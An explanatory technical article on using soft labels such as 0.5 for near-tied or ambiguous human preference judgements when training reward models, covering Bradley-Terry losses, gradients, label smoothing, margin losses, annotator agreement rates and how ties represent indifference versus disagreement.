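# Soft labels for ambiguous human feedback in reward learning

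## Why judgements near a threshold are hard to label

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for the behaviour they want. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those judgements by giving each behaviour or response a numerical score, and the system then trains against those predictions. Most projects record each judgement as 1 or 0, for instance 1 for "A is better" and 0 for "B is better". This is adequate when one option is plainly better, but when the two are nearly equal, the label may record a distinction that the judge never made. For such cases, designers can use a soft label, which is a number between 0 and 1, most often 0.5.

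### From judgements to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In a video game, the reward can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was motivated by harder tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people can recognise good work but cannot easily express it as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

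Their method runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of segments, which are clips of behaviour one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, fits its scores to all the comparisons collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. The researchers used 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, to train a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward formula.

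Developers of language models adopted the same scheme. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, contractors rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair in a ranking becomes a comparison for the reward model, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

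In both cases the policy trains only on the scores, so mistakes in the reward model can affect how the policy behaves. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and the same rally went on indefinitely. Stale data, rather than ambiguous labels, caused that failure, but ambiguous labels would also affect the policy through the reward model.

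### The Bradley-Terry model

Learning scores from comparisons requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score (for a segment, the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip) and σ is the logistic function. An option that scores the same as the alternative has a 50% chance of being preferred, one that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

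The assumption holds up reasonably well on at least one large dataset. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how often crowd workers had chosen the higher-scoring response at each size of score difference. Anthropic's reward models followed the logistic curve closely when trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, and were slightly under-confident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On that data, the recorded choices therefore split almost evenly when the score difference was near zero.

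Training needs a target for this probability. A hard label sets the target at 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. A soft label sets it between 0 and 1, at 0.75 for example. Either way, training uses a loss function called cross-entropy to shrink the gap between the predicted probability and the target. A hard label records which option the judge preferred but not by how much, so a judge who found A marginally better and a judge who found B appalling both produce a 1.

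### Two places where a boundary arises

The decision boundary is the point where the label changes, which for a preference pair is a score difference of zero. Two pairs just on either side of it may be almost indistinguishable, yet one is labelled 1 and the other 0.

Judges also rate items one at a time, and then somebody has to choose the boundary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI project in which labellers rated the overall quality of summaries from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent), with 4 meaning an okay summary with a lot of room for improvement. Suppose a team wanted a reward model that separates acceptable summaries from unacceptable ones, and cut this scale at 4, which OpenAI did not do. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 become 1, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, and a rating of 4 fits neither label. The team can use the same logistic function, with the cut-off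 c in place of the second response's reward: P(acceptable) = σ(r(x) − c).

The threshold treats small differences in ratings unevenly. If a labeller wavers between 6 and 7, the label is the same either way, but if they waver between 3 and 5, their choice reverses it. A summary rated 3 also gets the same label as one rated 1.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in two datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, the typical annotator routinely scored similar items at least 15 points apart, so a few careless people could not account for the gaps. Some of the gaps may reflect real differences between the items, but scores this unstable will still put many items near a cut-off on the wrong side of it. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores partly because they found that people gave much more consistent answers when comparing. Comparisons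 remove the problem of a drifting scale, but close pairs are still hard to label.

### A pair about running

HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, contains a good example. A user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine to get in shape. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" The other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The crowd worker chose the first.

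Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) identified this pair as an ambiguous preference in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For every pair, they averaged the margin by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one, and used this average as the preference strength. The running pair had a strength of 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a strength of 0.0027 means a 50.07% chance that a judge would choose as the worker did. A model one standard deviation away would give a chance of about 45% or 55%.

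The researchers printed two very different pairs beside it. In one, the worker preferred a refusal to disclose a singer's home address over a response that offered it, and the strength was 9.16, or a 99.99% chance. In the other, the worker preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. The strength was −5.86, or about a 0.3% chance, and the worker probably made a mistake. Hard labels give all three pairs the same training target of 1.

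Workers could indicate how strong their preference was, and Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker had gone beyond the weakest available grade. They left out ties and treated every remaining comparison as binary and of equal weight. The worker in the running example therefore apparently reported more than a minimal preference, so we can't simply conclude that the interface forced a choice between two equal responses. The worker may have liked that the chosen response picked up the word "running", or may have picked both the response and the grade arbitrarily. The near-zero strength shows only that the scores from ten reward models did not differ consistently between the two responses.

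There is some evidence that labels on such pairs carry little information in general. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the Fudan group's work, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to relabel the HH-RLHF validation set, sorted the pairs by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. The original labels matched GPT-4's for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the strongest preferences, but for only 54.4% in the group with preference strength nearest zero, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4's labels can be wrong, and it may itself have been guessing on those pairs, which would also suggest that the two responses in each pair are hard to tell apart.

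### How often judges agree

The Fudan papers cite agreement rates from 2022 as motivation. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. More recent figures are only somewhat higher. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models on legal questions, both report about 80% human agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had people judge the same pairs twice.

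| Source | Who agreed with whom | Rate | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% | Summaries only |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% | About 320 examples, which the researchers suspect were a poor subsample |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | A separate group of labellers reached 77.3 ± 1.3% |
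| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% | 300 samples, with a tie option |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators, double-blind | about 80% | A 5% sample of pairs that had already passed verification |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Judges with their own earlier choice | 68.0% | 10 people, 75 repeats |

The tasks, judges and answer options differ too much for these numbers to form a trend. An average agreement rate also doesn't show whether disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs or spread across all of them. A rate of 72.6% would result if judges chose at random on 55% of pairs and all agreed on the rest, or if all pairs were equally hard and each judge independently gave the better answer 84% of the time. Giving close pairs a different label makes sense only if the disagreement is concentrated in them.

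Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which set a model's summary against one written by a person, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, which set two summaries from the same model against each other. These figures exclude cases where a judge expressed indifference. Disagreement seems to grow as the options get closer. But agreement rose to about 95% in cases that the researchers had talked over, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from details one of them had missed rather than from the summaries being equally good.

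In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier answers hidden. Comparing each person's two judgements removes differences of taste between people. Participants favored the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases chance could easily produce it. If the difference is real, mild preferences are only a little more repeatable than chance, even when the judge is the person who wrote the query.

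### Where the half label comes from

Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for such cases in 2017. Their judges could prefer either segment, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. If a judge could not compare a pair, the researchers left it out of the database. They stored every other pair with a distribution μ over the two segments, which put all the weight on the preferred segment or, if the judge had marked them as equally good, half on each.

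Contractors were instructed to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task about balancing a pendulum, the instructions warned of many ties in which the pendulum had fallen over and many "can't tells" in which it was off the screen. People may also declare a tie for other reasons, which the instructions did not distinguish. In the Atari experiments, a simulated judge returned a tie whenever both clips had earned nothing. The researchers remark that these ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common.

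*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, keeps the convention. It writes the possible labels as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and discards incomparable pairs. In 2017 a human judge decided whether two segments were equally good, but one of B-Pref's simulated judges returns (0.5, 0.5) whenever the segments' total rewards differ by less than a fixed threshold. This creates an ambiguity band, a range around the decision boundary within which every item receives a soft label. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the band's half-width, the distance from the boundary to either edge.

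## What an intermediate label does in training

The threshold in B-Pref determines which pairs receive a soft label. How that label affects the reward model depends on the loss function, because training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

Take two responses, A and B. Write d for the reward difference r(A) − r(B), p = σ(d) for the predicted chance that a judge prefers A, and y for the label. The cross-entropy loss is:

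L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If y is 1, the second term disappears and the loss is −ln p, which falls as the model grows more confident in A. If y is 0, only −ln(1 − p) remains. For any label in between, both terms count, and raising p lowers the first but increases the second. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains reward models on this loss with labels anywhere from 0 to 1, with hard labels as a special case. Many projects always put the chosen response first and write the loss as −ln p alone, as Wang and colleagues do for their baseline. A team with code like that has to restore the second term before it can use a label of 0.5.

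### Where each label comes to rest

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to d, and training moves d against it. Since p changes with d at the rate p(1 − p), the first term of the loss contributes −y(1 − p) to the slope and the second contributes (1 − y)p. These add up to:

dL/dd = p − y

When the prediction is below the label, the gradient is negative and training raises A's reward relative to B's. When the prediction is above the label, training does the reverse. The loss is lowest where p = y, which happens at:

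d = ln(y / (1 − y))

This is the resting point of the label, the reward difference at which the pair stops pushing the model either way.

| Label y | Resting point | Lowest possible loss | Gradient at d = 0 | Gradient at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.562 | −0.25 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.325 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | −0.45 | −0.07 |
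| 1 | none | 0, never reached | −0.50 | −0.12 |

Labels below 0.5 mirror these, so 0.25 has its resting point at −1.10.

With a hard label, no finite value of d minimizes the loss. The gradient shrinks toward zero as d grows, from −0.12 at d = 2 to −0.018 at d = 4 and −0.00005 at d = 10, but it never changes sign. In practice, d stops growing because training ends or because gradients from other pairs oppose the increase. The network's design can also limit d. Lee and colleagues pass the reward for each time step through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, so two 50-step segments can differ by at most 100. That limit is too high to matter here, because p is indistinguishable from 1 well before d reaches it.

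The lowest possible loss also depends on the label. A dataset with many half labels has a higher training loss even if the model fits it perfectly, so comparing the losses of two models trained under different labelling schemes is misleading. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues compare labelling schemes by computing every model's evaluation loss against the same set of soft labels.

The resting points depend on the scale of the scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) divides the score by a constant β before applying the logistic function, which multiplies every resting point by β. With β = 0.1, the resting point for a label of 0.75 would be a gap of 0.11 instead of 1.10. A label of 0.5 is the exception, because its resting point is zero on any scale.

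### A pair with a gap of 2

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 3 and B at 1, so that d = 2 and p = 0.88. If the label is 1, the gradient is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. The model already ranks the pair correctly and with fair confidence, and training still pushes the two rewards apart. If the label is 0.5, the gradient is +0.38 and training pulls them together. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, the hard label moves them to 3.12 and 0.88, a gap of 2.24, and the half label moves them to 2.62 and 1.38, a gap of 1.24. (A real network adjusts parameters that all its scores share, so other responses would move too.)

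A hard label produces a much larger gradient when the score gap is small, which is where the label is least trustworthy. At the average scores that Wang and colleagues report, the pair about a running routine has a gap of 0.0027, and its hard label gives a gradient of −0.499. The pair about a singer's home address has a gap of 9.16 and a gradient of −0.0001. The running pair's gradient is nearly 5,000 times as large, even though that pair provides almost no information about what people prefer and the address pair provides a lot. With a label of 0.5, the running pair's gradient would be only +0.0007.

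Half labels help less when the original label is simply wrong. The pair about studying for a test has a gap of −5.86, and its hard label gives a gradient of −0.997. A half label roughly halves the gradient to −0.497, but this still pushes the two scores towards equality when they should stay apart.

In the example with d = 2, the half label's gradient of +0.38 is halfway between the −0.12 from a label of 1 and the +0.88 from a label of 0. Liu and colleagues show that, in general, averaging the loss over several labels gives the same result as using the average label once. A half label is therefore equivalent to two opposite hard labels, each at half weight. If many judges split evenly on a pair and the dataset kept all their answers, hard labels would also hold the gap at zero. But if only one person judged the pair, the gradient at d = 0 is either −0.5 or +0.5, with no opposite label to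 cancel it, and a large network can memorise that label.

Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the labels for each pair are right on average, meaning that their expected value equals the share of people who prefer A, then moving from binary labels to finer ones leaves the expected loss unchanged and cannot increase the Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and it limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The theorem does not quantify the benefit, and its condition is easy to violate. For example, labeling every close pair 0.5 violates it when the true split is 60 to 40.

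### Zero gradient does not mean no effect

A half label has no gradient at d = 0, but it still affects training because any change in the gap produces a gradient that pushes the gap back toward zero. If updates from other pairs move the gap to 0.4, for example, the half label's gradient becomes about +0.10. The rate at which the gradient changes with d, the curvature of the loss, is p(1 − p). This is greatest at d = 0, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at d = 2 and 0.018 at d = 4. At the gap where a label's gradient is zero, the curvature is y(1 − y), so a label of 0.5 resists small changes in the gap more strongly than any other label. Its curvature there is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for a label of 0.75 and 0.09 for 0.9.

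*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats this as a defect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on comparisons. DPO's reward for a response is a scaled logarithm of how much more likely the model is to produce it than a frozen copy of the model is. The loss is otherwise the same. The researchers argue that a label of 0.5 should mean the two answers are equally good, yet the gradient forces the model to balance them, which they consider an unnecessary update.

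The proposed geometric loss is −ln σ((2y − 1)d). With y = 1 it is the ordinary hard-label loss, and with y = 0.5 it is constant, so including an even pair is equivalent to dropping it. At d = 0 its gradient matches that of the soft-label loss for every y, but elsewhere the two can differ. In the soft-label loss, y sets the gap at which training stops pushing. At d = 2 and y = 0.75 the gap is already past that point, so the gradient is +0.13 and training narrows it. In the geometric loss, y sets the strength of the push instead, so the gradient at the same point is −0.13 and training continues to widen the gap.

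A small synthetic test in the same paper shows how stopping can lead to a worse policy. The test used 100 possible actions with a linear reward, and 500,000 training examples drawn from a distribution with two peaks, one of them in a low-reward region. The researchers trained a reward function with each loss, then computed the policy as the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the learned reward. Under the soft-label loss, the policy's most likely action stayed in the low-reward region. The hard-label and geometric losses moved probability to better actions.

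This is probably because training with soft labels recovers modest reward differences and stops there, and these were too small to outweigh the peak in the data, while the other losses keep increasing the differences without limit. A designer could get a similar effect by giving the reward more weight when training the policy, so this seems a weak reason to prefer exaggerated rewards.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead pulls the scores of tied responses together harder than a half label would. Its tie loss is ln(1 + e^|d|), which equals the half-label loss plus |d|/2. This is also the hard-label loss with the lower-scoring response labeled as preferred, so at d = 2 the gradient is +0.88, compared with +0.38 for the half label. As the gap closes, the half label's pull fades to zero, while the pull of this loss stays above 0.5 as long as any gap remains. The method weights this loss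 by how uninformative the recorded preference is, as estimated from the model's own scores.

### The same algebra for a single item

For an item that a judge rates by itself, setting d = r(x) − c, where c is the cut-off, gives the same loss, gradient and resting points. A half label moves the item's score towards c, and a label of 0.75 moves it towards c + 1.10. If the item scores c + 2, a half label lowers its score and a label of 1 raises it, with the same gradients of +0.38 and −0.12 respectively.

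In the example of summaries rated from 1 to 7 and cut at 4, a summary rated 4 would receive a half label, and training would hold its score at the cut-off c. Ratings of 5 and above would push scores upwards without limit. Unlike in the pairwise case, only one score moves, and the half-labelled items fix what a score means. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing for pairs, but here it would give every borderline summary an excellent score. If c is itself a trainable parameter, its gradient has the opposite sign, and a batch of half labels can move the cut-off towards the items' scores. Fixing c at 0 prevents this without restricting the model, because the network can shift its own scores.

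Soft labels for single items are also common outside reward learning. In knowledge distillation, a trained classifier (the teacher) labels examples with its predicted probabilities, and a student classifier learns to match them. Liu and colleagues apply their analysis to distillation. Soft labels from a teacher vary less than hard labels, which makes overfitting less likely, but the student also learns the teacher's errors. If the teacher has memorised its training data, it returns the original hard labels and the student gains nothing. The same trade-off applies when soft labels come from an earlier reward model.

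### Why ties alone teach nothing

Suppose every pair in the dataset is labelled 0.5. A reward model that gives every response the same score has d = 0 and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on each pair, which is the lowest loss possible with that label. Training can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with a reward model that cannot rank anything. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for their ties-only runs, which finished at an evaluation loss of 0.6931 with accuracy no better than guessing. The same can happen with single items labelled 0.5, where the loss is lowest when every score equals the cut-off.

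Ties become informative once other pairs separate some of the responses. Suppose A has a label of 0.9 against C, and B is tied with A. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores, both 2.20 higher than C's. The model then ranks B above C, although no judge compared them.

Ties can also conflict with preferences. With a fixed threshold of 10, three segments with total rewards of 12, 6 and 0 produce two ties, between the first and second and between the second and third, and one hard label for the first over the third. The hard label alone would make the gap between the learned rewards of the first and third segments grow indefinitely. The two half labels limit this gap. The combined loss is lowest when the second segment's learned reward is midway between the other two, which are 1.51 apart, giving a predicted probability of 82% that the first is preferred to the third. Half labels therefore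 also compress reward differences between pairs that did not receive them, and the compression is stronger when there are more half labels.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which is easily confused with the method described here, uses the same loss with intermediate targets. Lee and colleagues, following Christiano and colleagues, replace each label y with 0.9y + 0.05, so 1 becomes 0.95 and 0 becomes 0.05. These are the expected labels if judges answer at random 10% of the time. Every pair that a judge decided then has a resting point of 2.94 in the direction of the judge's choice.

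Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't mark any pair as ambiguous. The running pair and the home-address pair both receive 0.95. At d = 0, the gradient for the running pair changes only from −0.50 to −0.45, so an arbitrary choice still affects the model almost as much as it would without smoothing. A recorded tie stays at 0.5 under the formula, so a team can combine smoothing with tie labels. Lee and colleagues saw only marginal gains from smoothing when some of their simulated answers were wrong.

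The usual justification for smoothing is also different. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each recorded preference has been reversed with some fixed probability ε. The exact loss is then −ln((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)). Label smoothing replaces it with an upper bound, a weighted sum of the loss under the recorded label and the loss under the reversed one. For ε below one half, the exact loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so random reversals alone give no reason for a finite optimum, and the cap of 2.94 comes from using the upper bound.

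The term "conservative DPO" has two meanings. *Provably Robust DPO* uses it for this weighted sum with one fixed ε, while *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses it for a version in which every pair has its own label. The formula is identical, so the two can be distinguished only by checking whether the number depends on the pair.

### Margin losses

A margin loss does use preference strength, but only to push strong pairs further apart. It subtracts a margin m from the reward difference before applying the logistic function:

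L = −ln σ(d − m)

The gradient is σ(d − m) − 1. At d = 2 this is −0.12 with no margin, −0.27 with a margin of 1 and −0.73 with a margin of 3. It is negative for every m, so the loss has no minimum at any finite d. A larger margin only raises the value of d at which the gradient becomes small.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, sets the margin from the annotator's four-grade rating. The researchers tested margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In both sets the weakest grade has a margin of 0, which is equivalent to an ordinary hard label, so a pair that the annotator found nearly equal still receives a gradient of −0.50 at d = 0.

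Wang and colleagues tried both approaches with the same estimates of preference strength. Their adaptive margin sets m equal to the strength. Their printed equation puts the margin outside the logistic function, presumably by mistake, since it would not affect training there. Their soft-label method sets y = σ(strength), so by the formula for the resting point, the loss is lowest when d equals the strength. The table applies each method to their three example pairs. Its third row uses a half label for strengths near zero and hard labels for the rest.

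| Resting point under | Running routine (strength 0.0027) | Home address (9.16) | Studying for a test (−5.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | none | none | none |
| Label smoothing | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Half label near the boundary | 0 | none | none |
| Soft label from strength | 0.0027 | 9.16 | −5.86 |
| Adaptive margin | none | none | none |

For the mislabelled pair about studying, the soft label is 0.003, which effectively reverses the worker's choice. The adaptive margin is negative for this pair and only weakens the push towards the wrong answer, from −0.997 to −0.50 at the models' current scores. Wang and colleagues note that the margin does not stop a model from learning noisy labels.

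In the *Llama 2* experiments, adding a margin improved the reward model's accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better, but the larger set of margins reduced accuracy on pairs where the two responses were similar.

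## What a half label can stand for

A half label has the same effect on the loss no matter why the judge gave it. At least five situations can lead a judge to give one, and equal rewards are the right target in only some of them.

| Situation | What the judges think | Are equal rewards right? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Both options are equally good | Yes |
| Imperceptible difference | They notice no difference, though a small one exists | Approximately |
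| Even split | Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | On average, but perhaps not for any one person |
| Incomparability | They have no basis for ranking the options | There is no evidence either way |
| Two bad options | Neither option is acceptable | Only if the two are equally bad |

Indifference is a definite judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as "equal in value to" and lists it with "better" as the two fundamental ways of comparing values. Incomparability is the absence of such a judgement, but the two are easy to confuse because the judge declines to pick in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to improve one of the answers slightly. A judge who thought the answers exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, whereas a judge who couldn't weigh a funny answer against a thorough one will probably still have no preference. The test isn't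 conclusive, since the improvement may be too small to notice. A forced choice hides the distinction because, as Regenwetter et al. (2010) note, its rules don't let respondents express indifference.

A half label for two equally bad options is accurate, but it cannot record that both are bad, because adding a constant to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged. The reward model can learn that they are bad only from comparisons with better options. Christiano and colleagues treated two clips of a fallen pendulum as a tie, whereas the simulated judge in B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, can discard such a pair as incomparable if neither segment reaches a minimum total reward. Only the remaining pairs can receive (0.5, 0.5). However, Lee and colleagues tested one departure from perfect judgement at a time, so the judge that gave half labels had this minimum set to zero and would give a half label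 to two equally bad segments.

Papers also define the label differently. Lee and colleagues use (0.5, 0.5) for "equally preferable" segments. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robot arms, uses it for "incomparable" ones and keeps those pairs in the training data, with the same cross-entropy loss. Under that definition, training pulls the rewards of two segments together because a judge could not compare them, which is no evidence that they are equal. The definition probably had little effect on the simulated experiments in *SENIOR*, where a script preferred whichever segment had the higher environment reward. It could matter with human judges, although the method is also designed to avoid hard comparisons by selecting pairs in which the robot moves visibly and in different directions.

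### Indifference and disagreement

Suppose ten people judge each of two pairs. All ten find the responses in the first pair equally good, but in the second pair, five would almost always choose A and the other five would almost always choose B. Both pairs get a label of 0.5. Keeping the votes on the second pair as separate hard labels makes no difference, because equal numbers of opposite hard labels average to 0.5.

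A gap of zero is correct for the indifferent group but may not describe anyone in the divided group. If the personal reward difference were +4 for half of the people and −4 for the rest, the first half would choose A 98% of the time and the second half 2%, which averages to 50%. The same problem arises with uneven votes. A label of 0.6 has its resting point at a gap of 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60% of people strongly prefer it.

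*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) criticizes soft labels mainly because a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the share of votes for each response produced smaller gaps than models trained on the majority vote.

A reward gap of zero doesn't distinguish between people being indifferent and people being firmly divided. The policy can give either response if everyone is indifferent, but if people are divided, each response disappoints half of them, and a third option, such as asking what the user wants, might be better than both.

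Firm splits seem to be fairly common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and could report a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper inferred preferences for 12,000 pairs from the differences. It set aside pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% and 15% respectively, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

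Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset to work out why people disagreed. A dispute could have more than one cause. Length was a factor in 38% of MultiPref disputes and 44% of HelpSteer2 disputes. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. An unclear request was a factor in about a fifth of disputes, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes.

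That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' own interpretation of the causes, and a single judgement per annotator cannot show whether a preference is stable or passing. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often reversed their earlier choices, so some of the annotators who disagreed here might have answered differently on another day.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap could be used to identify the divisive pairs. They scored each reward model by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual vote, which is nearly the same as training on soft labels, gave 0.438 and 0.489.

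Scores slightly below chance mean that the divisive pairs had, if anything, larger gaps than the others, perhaps partly because the others included many pairs that annotators agreed were ties. The model trained on all votes was less confident than the majority-vote model both on pairs with a clear winner (0.67 against 0.79 on MultiPref) and on agreed ties (0.58 against 0.66). Soft labels made the model more cautious in general, but its gaps were still not a useful guide to disagreement.

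### Ties on easy questions

A draw need not mean that two competitors are equally able, either. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied arenas, which are websites that rate language models by having users compare responses from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of comparisons in their three datasets were draws. Chatbot Arena's Bradley-Terry system treats a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which is a half label counted twice.

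When the researchers skipped these updates, the ratings became slightly better at predicting later results, including later draws. Accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley-Terry. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

To see when draws occur, they then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on questions rated 0 for subjectivity. The difference between the two compared models' ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of comparisons where it was largest.

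This is a stronger argument against half labels in leaderboards than in reward learning. Two models that both answer an easy question correctly are not necessarily equally capable. But a reward model scores their responses, which may well be equally good. In both settings, draws have causes that the update rule does not account for.

### Two ties and a preference

Another objection is that imperceptible differences can add up to a noticeable one. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that anyone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C.

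*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups. The first has one cube's worth of sugar, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more, so the last has five. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers the first to the last.

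Luce called preferences with this structure a semiorder. For a finite set of options, Suzuki gives a theorem by Scott and Suppes. Given a positive threshold δ, preferences form a semiorder exactly when someone can assign each option a score u such that:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

This is an ambiguity band with half-width δ. Lee and colleagues' simulated judge applies the same rule, so its ties are not transitive.

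Half labels cannot represent this on their own, because equality is transitive. If a dataset contained only the 400 ties between neighbouring cups, training would give all 401 cups the same reward, which would not reflect the person's preference for less sugar.

One comparison between options that are far enough apart can bring the order back. The earlier example of three segments with total rewards of 12, 6 and 0 has this form. Call them C, B and A, so that A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A, giving labels of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two ties enter the loss in the same way, and the loss is convex, so the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C at the minimum. Call this gap g. The gradient is zero when:

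(σ(g) − 0.5) + (σ(2g) − 1) = 0

The first bracket is the half label's pull towards equality, and the second is the hard label's push. They balance at g ≈ 0.76.

At that gap, the model predicts a 68% chance that a judge prefers C to B, even though the judge called that pair a tie. The hard label alone would leave B's position unknown. Adding the two ties places B between A and C, but the model then predicts moderate preferences in the pairs the judge called ties.

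The fit is even better in the coffee example. With 400 half labels between neighbours and a single hard label between the first and last cups, the loss is lowest when neighbouring cups differ by about 0.014 in reward and the first and last differ by 5.6. The model would then prefer the first cup to the last with 99.6% probability, and one neighbour to the other with 50.4% probability, which is close to how the person behaves. But a judge would also tie many cups that are further apart, and each extra half label between them would compress the scale. The objection is therefore most serious for datasets that mostly compare near-equals, such as several responses from one model to the same prompt.

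### Keeping more than the average

Judges can avoid some of this confusion by recording why they did not choose. The "tie" and "can't tell" buttons in Christiano and colleagues' interface partly let judges do this, and arena interfaces may also separate ties between good responses from ties between bad ones. The designer can then use half labels for indifference and leave out incomparable pairs. But one judge does not know whether others would disagree, so detecting a split requires several votes on the same pair.

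Datasets have often omitted individual annotators' judgements. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 included only combined judgements until Zhang and colleagues published the individual ones. The original HelpSteer2 release also left out the pairs with high disagreement, which a model would need in order to learn about splits between annotators.

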